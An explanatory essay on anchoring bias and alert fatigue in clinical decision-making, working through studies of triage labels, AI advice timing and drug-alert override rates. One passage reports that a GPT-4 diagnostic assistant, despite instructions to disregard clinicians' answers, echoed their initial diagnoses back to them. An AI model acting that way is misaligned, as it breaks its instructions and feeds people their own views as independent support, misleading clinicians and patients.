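Anchoring means adjusting too little from early information when later evidence calls for a bigger change. Suppose a doctor reads "heart failure" in an on-screen note before she meets a breathless patient. She then learns that he has a swollen calf and has just taken a long flight, both of which suggest a blood clot. She is anchoring if she gives the calf and the flight less weight than she would have if she had read the note last.

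The order in which a doctor learns the findings shouldn't matter, because under Bayes' rule the doctor starts with the odds of a diagnosis and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each finding. This ratio is how common the finding is among patients with the disease, divided by how common it is among patients without it.

final odds = starting odds × ratio for finding 1 × ratio for finding 2

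The product of the likelihood ratios is the same in either order, so two doctors who know the same facts should reach the same probability. If the findings are related, the second ratio has to account for the first finding, but the order still makes no difference.

### A painful foot

Doctors often call any failure to change a diagnosis "anchoring", which confuses it with three other problems. A case in Etchells (2015), *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications*, helps separate them. A 61-year-old man who had once had a stroke went to his doctor with burning pain and numbness in his left foot. The doctor diagnosed nerve damage. He came back six times over about two months, and clinicians repeated the diagnosis each time. The real cause was probably a blocked artery, and he eventually lost the leg above the knee.

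Premature closure means ending the search for a diagnosis once one seems to fit. The first doctor apparently didn't consider arterial disease, although Etchells cites research that found it in 15% of primary care patients with foot pain.

Confirmation bias is seeking evidence that agrees with what one already believes. A doctor who suspects nerve damage might ask about tingling in the painful foot, but a blocked artery can cause that too. Asking about the other foot would be more useful, because this kind of nerve damage usually affects both. Etchells cites a study in which only 17% of medical students looked for information that could distinguish between the main possibilities.

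Framing effects occur when different wording of the same facts changes people's decisions. Etchells contrasts two descriptions of the same man, "return visit for peripheral neuropathy" and "unexplained progressive left foot pain". The first makes nerve damage sound like a settled diagnosis.

Strictly speaking, the anchoring error was failing to lower the probability of nerve damage as the pain got worse on one side only. A doctor can consider every alternative, ask all the right questions and still make this error by giving the answers too little weight. A list of other possible diagnoses might therefore prevent premature closure without preventing anchoring. Knowing about the amputation also makes all these errors look more obvious than they were at the time.

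### Numbers and diagnoses as anchors

Psychologists have mostly studied anchoring with numbers. In the standard experiment, people first say whether a quantity is above or below some irrelevant figure, then estimate it themselves. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, had 191 family physicians in Iowa read about a breathless 32-year-old woman. Some first judged whether her chance of having a clot in the lung was above or below 1%, and the others whether it was above or below 90%. The physicians given 1% then estimated her chance at 23% on average, compared with 53% for those given 90%. Telling some of the physicians that a patient group would review their answers made no difference.

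The number had no detectable effect on what the physicians would do next. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the anchor also distorted the physicians' sense of scale, so that a given risk felt smaller after they had thought about 90%. A simpler explanation is that a lung clot is dangerous enough to investigate whether its estimated probability is 23% or 53%. Most of the physicians chose to order tests without starting treatment.

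If this is right, an anchor on a probability changes care only when it moves the estimate across the threshold for acting. An anchor in a quantity field has a more direct effect, because the number entered is the amount ordered. A doctor who would have prescribed 6 tablets but only adjusts a preset 15 down to 10 prescribes four extra tablets.

Experience doesn't seem to protect clinicians much against anchoring. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave 124 medical providers and trainees scenarios that included a value from an earlier assessment. The participants anchored on that value, and the effect did not vary significantly between medical students and practising physicians.

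A diagnosis can act as an anchor too, but it is harder to study because it usually carries real information. Etchells describes a randomised trial in which physicians were 10% more likely to list heart disease first if they read that another doctor suspected it. Physicians should give a colleague's opinion some weight, so the shift alone doesn't prove a bias, and it is hard to say how large the shift should be.

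Electronic records supply both kinds of anchor. The triage nurse records the reason for the visit before the doctor meets the patient, the last dose or test result often appears beside the new one, and decision-support software may suggest a diagnosis. Copied notes are especially misleading because readers can mistake them for independent opinions. If six notes in a row give the same diagnosis, five of the clinicians may only have copied the first.

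### The heart failure label

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in real diagnoses. They studied 108,019 emergency department visits at American veterans' hospitals from 2011 to 2018, all by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a clot in the lung.

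A triage nurse entered the reason for each visit, which the doctor could see. The Hospitalist illustrates this with the entries "Shortness of breath" and "Shortness of breath/HF". Nurses named heart failure (HF) in 4,392 visits, or 4.1%. Ly and colleagues compared these with other visits to the same physician, adjusting for differences between patients.

| | Heart failure named | Heart failure not named |
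|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the emergency department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Testing for clots was 4.6 percentage points less common when the nurse had named heart failure (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 5.7), a relative drop of about a third. The delay of 15.5 minutes is less certain (interval 5.7 to 25.3).

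In the raw counts, emergency departments found 231 of the 1,081 clots that doctors diagnosed within 30 days (21%) when the label was absent, and two of 43 when it was present. At the 21% rate they would have found about nine of the 43, so the label may have delayed about seven diagnoses in 4,392 visits. Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they expect anchoring to be a minor cause of delayed diagnosis overall.

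The testing figures are a little harder to interpret than the diagnoses. A commentary on JournalFeed, a site that summarises medical research, points out that doctors also order some of the counted tests for other reasons. The counted tests included chest scans with contrast and leg ultrasounds, so part of the gap could reflect fewer searches for other problems.

### What the label should add

Every patient in the study already had a diagnosis of heart failure, so the label may only have repeated something the doctor knew or could look up. Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has a 10% chance of a clot, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns from his record that he has heart failure. If heart failure is half as common among patients with clots as among other breathless patients, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, so the odds fall to 1 to 18 and the probability to 5.3%. Lowering the estimate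 is good reasoning, because heart failure is another explanation for his breathlessness.

Next she sees "HF" in the triage note. If it only repeats the diagnosis in the record, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability should stay at 5.3%. If she halves the odds again, she counts the same fact twice and gets 2.7%.

But the nurse may have had a reason for mentioning heart failure in one patient and not another. In the previous year, 43.6% of the labelled patients had been in hospital for heart failure, compared with 25.5% of the others. The labelled patients were also less likely to have a fast heartbeat (13.7% against 21.2%), recent cancer or a previous clot, all of which make a lung clot more likely. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they couldn't adjust for everything a nurse might notice, such as swelling in both legs. A nurse might also recognise a patient who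 comes in with worsening heart failure every few months. If the label reflected such observations, it would be new evidence, and doctors would be right to test less.

Ly and colleagues reply that if nurses had been picking out patients with a lower risk of clots, fewer of those patients should have had one, but the 30-day rates were almost equal. In the raw counts, the label appeared in 3.8% of visits followed by a clot diagnosis and 4.1% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 0.94. That would lower a 10% probability of a clot only to about 9.5%, which seems too weak an effect to justify a third less testing.

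This reply is good but not conclusive. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference in 30-day rates runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the labelled patients' risk could have been about a fifth lower. A difference of that size could matter if many patients were close to the point where a test seems worthwhile.

The 30-day figure may also include clots that formed after the visit. Ly and colleagues assume that the clots were already there, but almost four-fifths of the clots in unlabelled patients were diagnosed only after the patient left the emergency department. Time in hospital raises the risk of clots, and the labelled patients had more severe heart failure. New clots in this group could have hidden a lower risk at the time of the visit. But doctors tested the labelled patients less and may have missed more of their clots, which would mean their true risk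 was higher than the figures suggest.

What patients said, rather than the label, may have influenced the doctors. Patients who tell the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tell the doctor the same thing. Ly and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. If it explains the result, changing the triage field would have little effect.

In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?—Reply* (2023), Ly and Song agree with their critics Aberegg and Graham that earlier research on anchoring concerned numbers and that controlled experiments on diagnoses would be useful. An experiment could show doctors the same label at random either before or after they examine the patient. The veterans' data can't show whether the timing mattered, because the nurse always entered the label first.

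Sources also disagree about what to fix. Ly told UCLA Health that medical teams should avoid anchoring their colleagues when they pass on information, while JournalFeed's commentary locates the problem in how doctors respond to that information. The experiments with numbers favour Ly's approach. Brewer and colleagues describe earlier attempts to remove anchoring by warning people about it or offering $50 for the most accurate answer, none of which worked. But leaving a diagnosis out of the triage note withholds useful information from a doctor who doesn't already know about it.

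### Software advice as an anchor

An AI estimate can also influence a doctor's judgment. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. In their final answers, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, although following advice is not in itself anchoring.

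Whether 0.44 is too much depends on how accurate the AI is. If the expert's errors and the AI's errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weight for the AI's estimate is

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s* is the typical size of the expert's errors and *a* that of the AI's. If both are equally accurate, *w* is 0.5. If the AI's errors are twice as large, it is 0.2, and if they are half as large, it is 0.8. A weight of 0.44 could therefore be too high, too low or about right. The experts' accuracy improved overall with the AI, which suggests that they gained from listening to it.

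Time pressure raised the weight on the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring. But time pressure also raised the experts' average error when they worked alone, from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. By the formula above, if 0.41 was the right weight without a time limit, the right weight with one was about 0.47. This calculation is rough, but it shows that relying more on software when rushed can be sensible.

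Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, also argues that an anchor can be a useful starting point and that the error lies only in adjusting too little from it. For example, someone bidding for a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra room. Rosbach and colleagues always showed the AI's estimate together with the image, so they couldn't tell whether showing it early gave it extra weight.

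### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgment

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when radiologists saw an AI's findings. They randomly assigned 19 veterinary radiologists to one of two ways of reading 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's findings with each X-ray. The other group recorded a provisional reading first, then saw the findings and could revise their reading.

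Radiologists who made a judgment before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their provisional readings. Seeing the advice early therefore increased its influence. But this AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and the group that saw its advice early performed slightly better. Timing made very little difference for life-threatening findings. Judging first didn't make the readings take longer.

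*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports a more favourable result for making a judgment before seeing AI advice. Physicians thought aloud as they diagnosed cases. Some received AI advice after making their own diagnosis, some received it alongside the case, and some received none. Those who received it afterwards were the most accurate, and those who received none were the least accurate. Physicians who judged first also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. The timing of the advice seems to have changed how hard they thought, as well as how much weight they gave the AI.

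Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the software's advice can anchor on their own answer instead. In interviews for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians tended to stay close to the diagnoses they had listed before using the AI. The researchers suspect that their two-stage design made this worse. An experiment with student teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found that judging first offers some protection against bad advice, but the researchers warn that it could also make people resist good advice.

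Clinicians who make their own diagnosis first don't always stick to it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before seeing the AI's diagnosis. When the two conflicted, they accepted the AI's in 395 of 499 cases (79%), and 96% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. Professors accepted it in 66% of conflicts, less often than residents.

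The veterinary radiologists may have kept their readings because their cases were harder to settle. Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose X-rays on which experts disagreed, so a conflicting opinion was weaker evidence of a mistake. The ear study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it shows that clinicians can change their minds but not how the order affected them.

### When the order changes the advice

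Conversational AI creates a further problem, because what the clinician types can change what the software recommends. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with 70 American physicians. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and could then revise them.

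Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its analysis first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The difference of 3.0 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Both scores were higher than the 75% that physicians who gave their analysis first had scored before seeing the AI's.

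The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for a patient. This is some evidence against making clinicians answer first, though the interval runs from 1.1 to 16 points and the physicians were not treating real patients. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved these decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

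The two groups got different advice, however. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI had instructions to disregard the clinician's answers, but those answers seem to have influenced it anyway. A physician who gets her own ideas back from the software may take them as independent support, much as the nurse in San Francisco did with the barcode match.

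The trial is therefore a fair comparison of two ways of working with this system, but it can't isolate the effect of timing on physicians. Putting the AI second may have helped less than putting fixed software second would, because the AI's second opinion was less independent. A cleaner design would generate the AI's analysis from the case alone, save it, and show the same text either before or after the physician's answer.

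### Separating anchoring from automation bias

Anchoring and automation bias can both lead a doctor to accept wrong software advice, but researchers can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. Anchoring is the cause if the doctor's decision changes when the same advice appears earlier or later. If the decision changes when only the source does, for instance when the same words are attributed to a colleague instead of to software, the cause is automation bias.

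Suppose researchers give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in four versions and count how many accept it. These figures are invented:

| | Before the doctor's own diagnosis | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to software | 50% | 35% |
| Attributed to a colleague | 40% | 25% |

Moving the advice from before to after lowers acceptance by 15 percentage points, whatever the source. This is the anchoring effect. Attributing the advice to software instead of a colleague raises acceptance by 10 percentage points at either time, which is the automation effect. The automation effect is a bias only if the doctors have no good reason to think the software is more reliable than the colleague.

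*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice attributed to either an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate in both cases. Some of the harm people blame on automation may therefore come from bad advice, whatever its source.

Both tests are better than counting how often doctors agree with wrong software, because doctors can make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians' diagnoses matched it in 56.9% of cases if they had seen it and 40.4% if they had not. The difference was not statistically significant.

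In the timing test, a doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the advice both sees the advice later and commits herself to an answer. If she then follows the advice less often, either change could be the reason. Adding a group that studies the case for the same time but records nothing before seeing the advice would separate the two effects. If this group follows wrong advice no more often than the group that recorded a diagnosis, hospitals could delay the advice without asking clinicians to commit themselves first.

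## Alert fatigue, and when dismissing an alert is reasonable

Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. An override is a sign of alert fatigue only if the clinician should have acted on the alert and would have done so if there had been fewer alerts or better ones. Most studies of alerts don't measure either condition, although overrides are usually attributed to fatigue.

### Measures of alert fatigue

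Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition of alert fatigue. Only one review gave a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. That number measures a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself, since a doctor might respond well to 50 useful alerts a day but ignore five useless ones. Ten of the reviews reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, but only three reported how often the overrides were appropriate.

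Some definitions of alert fatigue imply that the clinician is at fault. Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, call it a "chronic negligence" of pertinent or urgent reminders, though they accept that doctors can justifiably ignore others. Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued is also an incomplete test, because they could miss an important warning without feeling tired of warnings. Some of the hospital clinicians interviewed by Newton and colleagues (2026) for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they felt no fatigue because they didn't rely on the alerts.

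Ray and colleagues propose a better measure: a statistically significant, sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences. The fall has to last because a busy week or a bad winter could cause a short one. They say the measure still needs testing.

Measuring alert fatigue by the fall in a doctor's share of appropriate responses has two practical problems. A hospital that has shown its doctors thousands of alerts a year for a decade has no baseline from before fatigue could set in. The measure can also barely change when a doctor stops reading alerts altogether. If 93% of alerts are irrelevant and a doctor who used to judge every alert correctly starts closing them all unread, her share of appropriate responses falls only from 100% to 93%, although she now misses every relevant alert. Researchers would see the change much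 more clearly if they counted responses to relevant alerts separately.

### Overload and desensitisation

Overload means a clinician has too much to process at once, while desensitisation means she responds less because she has seen the same alert, or alerts in general, so many times before. Removing uninformative alerts should help immediately if the problem is overload. If clinicians have become desensitised to an old alert, changing its appearance might help even if the total number of alerts stays the same.

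Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

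Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30% lower acceptance rate for each additional reminder. The rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. It did not detectably vary with the number of patients or visits, so a heavy workload alone doesn't seem to explain the overrides.

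The number of accepted reminders can rise even when the acceptance rate falls by 30%, because the rate applies to more reminders. A clinician who goes from one reminder per visit to two would accept 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as many as before. Going from three to four would give 4 × 0.7 / 3 = 0.93 times as many. On these figures, reminders beyond about the third don't increase the number accepted, as one would expect if clinicians have time to act on only a few things per visit. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2. This calculation assumes that the differences between clinicians show what would happen to one clinician who received more reminders, which an observational study can't establish.

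Clinicians may override repeated reminders because they are keeping to an earlier decision, rather than because of fatigue. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A repeat is often about a question the clinician has already answered, and giving the same answer again may be sensible.

Ancker and colleagues found no evidence of desensitisation, but their test was weak. It covered six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder. Patients who came in later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. The clinicians also saw thousands of other reminders a year, so they may have been desensitised before the new ones appeared. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting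 patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Clinicians don't always accept fewer alerts over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* tracked an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain NSAIDs. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no clear trend.

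Stronger evidence that exposure matters comes from Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*. They studied one alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, which appeared without interrupting the doctor's work when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. Their data covered 418 physicians and 55,649 visits. The other alerts the researchers counted were reminders about care, not drug alerts.

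| Reminders the physician had seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted response to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

Competing alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. Physicians responded to 35% of depression alerts when there were no others and 30% when there were at least three. The effect was clear only for physicians in the middle two rows of the table. Those in the bottom row rarely responded, no matter how many other alerts appeared.

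These results suggest that clinicians become desensitised to alerts in general. They don't contradict Ancker and colleagues, who tested whether clinicians tire of one particular reminder as it gets older. But Murad and colleagues counted any click inside the alert as a response, including a click on a button stating that the patient was already receiving treatment. A doctor who treated the depression without touching the alert counted as not responding, so the figures measure how often doctors used the alert rather than how well they cared for patients.

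Physicians responded to 50% to 60% of the depression alerts until mid-2019, when the average number of competing alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually. Murad and colleagues didn't adjust for the date, so growing familiarity with the depression alert could also account for part of the decline.

### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right to

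Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

More recent reviews have pooled override rates for drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an average of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found an average of 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%). Neither average is much use for predicting the rate at a particular hospital, because almost all the variation between studies in the 2024 review reflected real differences rather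 than chance, and the rates in the 2025 review ranged from 55% to 96%.

The share of inappropriate overrides varied even more, from 3% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. Part of the reason is that different kinds of alert deserve different responses. The review by Poly and colleagues includes an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues that shows this well:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
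|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Hospital prefers another drug | 85% | 57% |

Clinicians inappropriately overrode about 6% of all allergy alerts (77% overridden × 8% of overrides inappropriate) and 53% of all interaction alerts (60% × 88%). A hospital that looked only at override rates would worry more about allergy alerts than interaction alerts.

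Ray and colleagues use this study to suggest a test for fatigue. If fatigue alone explained the overrides, clinicians should override every type of alert at a similar rate, so the most relevant type would have the most inappropriate overrides. The rates in this study differ widely. Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, or that those alerts were badly designed. The test is useful but not decisive, because clinicians could tire of interaction alerts while still paying attention to warnings about duplicates.

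The figures also depend heavily on who judges the overrides and by what standard. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judged 68% of 496 interaction-alert overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study, although both covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011. Slight and colleagues even picked the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. The hospitals had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, so one would expect fewer overrides to be justified. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, but this shows only that they apply the same criteria.

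Some inappropriate overrides are dangerous. In one intensive care study in the review by Poly and colleagues, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides may have involved sicker patients, and hindsight may have made the reviewers harsher. Still, a sixfold difference is hard to dismiss, so a hospital can't assume its doctors are ignoring only useless alerts.

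### Where "28 of 382" comes from

Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026) reports that only 28 of 382 alerts generated in an emergency department over ten months were clinically appropriate. Those 382 were an unrepresentative sample of the 39,286 alerts the department generated in the period studied.

In the original study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues examined 20 drug alerts at a large hospital in Seoul. They chose alerts that doctors frequently overrode, expecting these to be less relevant, and excluded interaction alerts and those that were hard to evaluate. For most of the 20 alerts, they took ten cases that the software had logged as overridden and ten logged as followed. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed each patient's record.

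The result, 7.3%, therefore applies to a set of alerts that the researchers expected to be poor. Rare and common alerts also count about equally toward it. The alerts were passive (they appeared on the screen without requiring a response), so the findings may not apply to pop-ups. The reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant (kappa 0.47) and less on whether the doctor had responded well (0.28).

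The more interesting results concern what the doctors did:

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers couldn't judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Doctors followed 46% of the relevant alerts and at most 4% of the irrelevant ones, so they were not ignoring alerts blindly, but they still overrode more than half of the relevant ones. Reviewers judged 92.4% of all responses appropriate. Ignoring every alert would have scored slightly higher, at 92.7%, because it would have been the right response to all 354 irrelevant alerts.

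Software logs can also make doctors look more compliant than they are. Of the 182 alerts that the log recorded as followed, at least 155 were overrides, because the doctor ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

### Why most alerts are false

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on how common harmful orders are as well as on how accurate the software is. Let *h* be the share of orders that are harmful. The software's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of harmful orders that trigger an alert, and its specificity, *t*, is the share of harmless orders that don't. True alerts then make up *hs* of all orders, and false alerts make up (1 − *h*)(1 − *t*), so

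positive predictive value = *hs* / [*hs* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *t*)]

Suppose doctors place 10,000 orders, 1% of them are harmful, and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful order | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless order | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of 8.3%. The software classifies 90% of orders correctly, but 11 of every 12 alerts are false because harmless orders outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

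Detecting more of the harmful orders would barely raise the positive predictive value, which would reach only 9.2% even with perfect sensitivity. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alerts to 99 and raise the positive predictive value to 48%.

Real rates of harm can be lower than 1%. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* reports that 200 of 37,229 potential drug interactions at five Australian hospitals, or 0.5%, led to harm. At that rate, software with the same accuracy would have a positive predictive value of 4.3%. Narrower rules can produce a higher proportion of useful alerts. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* describes a tool with 20 rules for dangerous drug situations. Hospital pharmacists intervened in response to 90 of its 447 alerts, or 20%.

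The figure also depends on what counts as a real problem. An alert can be pharmacologically correct but irrelevant to the patient, so Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) evaluate correctness and relevance separately in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*. *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) covers 1,186 admissions to Australian hospitals. The patient had a potential interaction in 831 of them, a clinically relevant one in 505, and actual harm in 11. If software had shown one alert for each of the 831, its positive predictive value would have been 61% if clinical relevance were the standard and 1.3% if harm were. Harm is probably too strict a standard, because a dangerous combination may do no damage if a nurse notices the first symptoms.

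### When reading an alert pays

If 11 of every 12 alerts are false, a doctor should override most of them, but not necessarily unread, because she may have to read an alert to find out whether it is true. Like a default, an alert is worth checking when the chance that it is true, multiplied by the harm that reading it would avert, outweighs the time and effort of reading it.

The time spent reading alerts is usually a small part of their burden. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) examined 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. The median alert stayed open for 2.4 seconds in hospital and 3.6 seconds in clinics, and the typical clinician spent less than a minute a month on alerts. The study left out drug-interaction alerts, and the busiest 5% of clinicians saw an average of 169 alerts a month, far more than the rest. Even so,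 the main burden is probably the interruption, which can make a doctor lose her train of thought.

Suppose reading an alert and getting back to work takes 30 seconds. If one alert in 12 is true, a doctor spends six minutes on alerts for each true one, so reading them is worthwhile if a true alert averts harm that outweighs six minutes of the doctor's time. Almost any serious drug error is worse than that, so a positive predictive value of 8% doesn't justify leaving alerts about such errors unread. If only one in 1,000 were true, the doctor would spend more than eight hours for each true alert, and ignoring warnings about minor problems would be reasonable.

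An alert prevents almost no harm when it adds nothing to what the doctor already knows. In the study of NSAID alerts, clinicians accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no record of taking an NSAID before, but only 40% for patients with such a record. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug would probably tolerate it again, though past tolerance doesn't guarantee safety at a higher dose or over a longer course.

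An alert can also reach someone who can't act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts physicians to verify a new patient's home medicines. It fires if the physician opens that part of the record before the pharmacists have done their share. Other alerts come at the wrong moment. A clinician described to Newton and colleagues how they opened a chart for a specific purpose and were prompted to update the patient's resuscitation status. Dismissing that alert is reasonable if the clinician returns to the task later, but the alert may not reappear at a better time.

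### How trivial alerts hide grave ones

The rule is easy to apply when a doctor can tell at a glance what kind of alert she is facing. If all alerts look alike, she has to decide based on their combined track record whether to read each one.

Suppose a hospital's software produces 20 grave alerts a year, of which five are true, and reading a true one averts harm equal to ten hours of a doctor's time. Reading a grave alert is then worth an average of 25% × 10 hours = 2.5 hours, far more than the 30 seconds it takes. Now suppose the software also produces 9,980 trivial alerts that look the same and never matter. The chance that any given alert is true falls to five in 10,000, so reading one is worth an average of 0.05% × 10 hours = 18 seconds, less than the 30 seconds it takes.

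On these figures, reading all 10,000 alerts would take 83 hours and prevent harm worth 50 hours. If the grave alerts looked different in a way doctors could trust, reading only those would take ten minutes and prevent the same harm. The same grave alerts lose their value to the reader when they are mixed with trivial ones that look alike. A doctor who closes every alert unread is therefore making a reasonable choice, though it leaves five serious errors uncorrected. Whoever added the trivial alerts is largely responsible for those errors, even if each addition seemed harmless at the time.

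The calculation above morally justifies ignoring alerts only if the doctor gives full weight to the harm a missed warning could do to the patient. If she considers only the inconvenience to herself, she will stop reading alerts too early, because the patient is the one harmed when she misses a warning.

Alerts in real software are rarely identical, and clinicians take some account of the differences. At Duke, alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as other alerts, though extra clicks took up some of that time. The doctors in Seoul also followed relevant alerts much more often than irrelevant ones.

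Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may also use probability matching, which means responding to a signal about as often as it proves right. This departure from the rule is harder to defend. When alerts look alike, either all of them are worth reading or none are, so reading only some is a mistake. In the earlier example, a doctor who read a random one in 12 of the 1,080 alerts would spend a twelfth of the time and find only seven or eight of the 90 harmful orders.

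### From override rates to alert fatigue

People often treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Clinicians override most alerts.
2. Overriding an alert is usually an inappropriate response.
3. So clinicians usually respond inappropriately to alerts.
4. They respond inappropriately because there are too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones.
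5. So high override rates show that clinicians have alert fatigue.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, at least for drug alerts. The second premise is often false. In the example of 10,000 orders, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 990 of 1,080, or 92%. A doctor who missed half of the true alerts would override 96%, and one who closed every alert unread would override 100%. The three doctors would stop 90, 45 and none of the harmful orders, respectively, yet their override rates would differ by only eight percentage points. A hospital with a 90% override rate could therefore have excellent doctors and poor software.

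A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't rule out alert fatigue, because a dismissal can be correct by luck. A doctor who closes every alert unread is right 92% of the time, but only because most alerts are false. A high override rate doesn't establish fatigue either. The more important measure is how often doctors override true alerts. In the Seoul study they overrode 15 of 28, which is a worrying share, though the sample is small.

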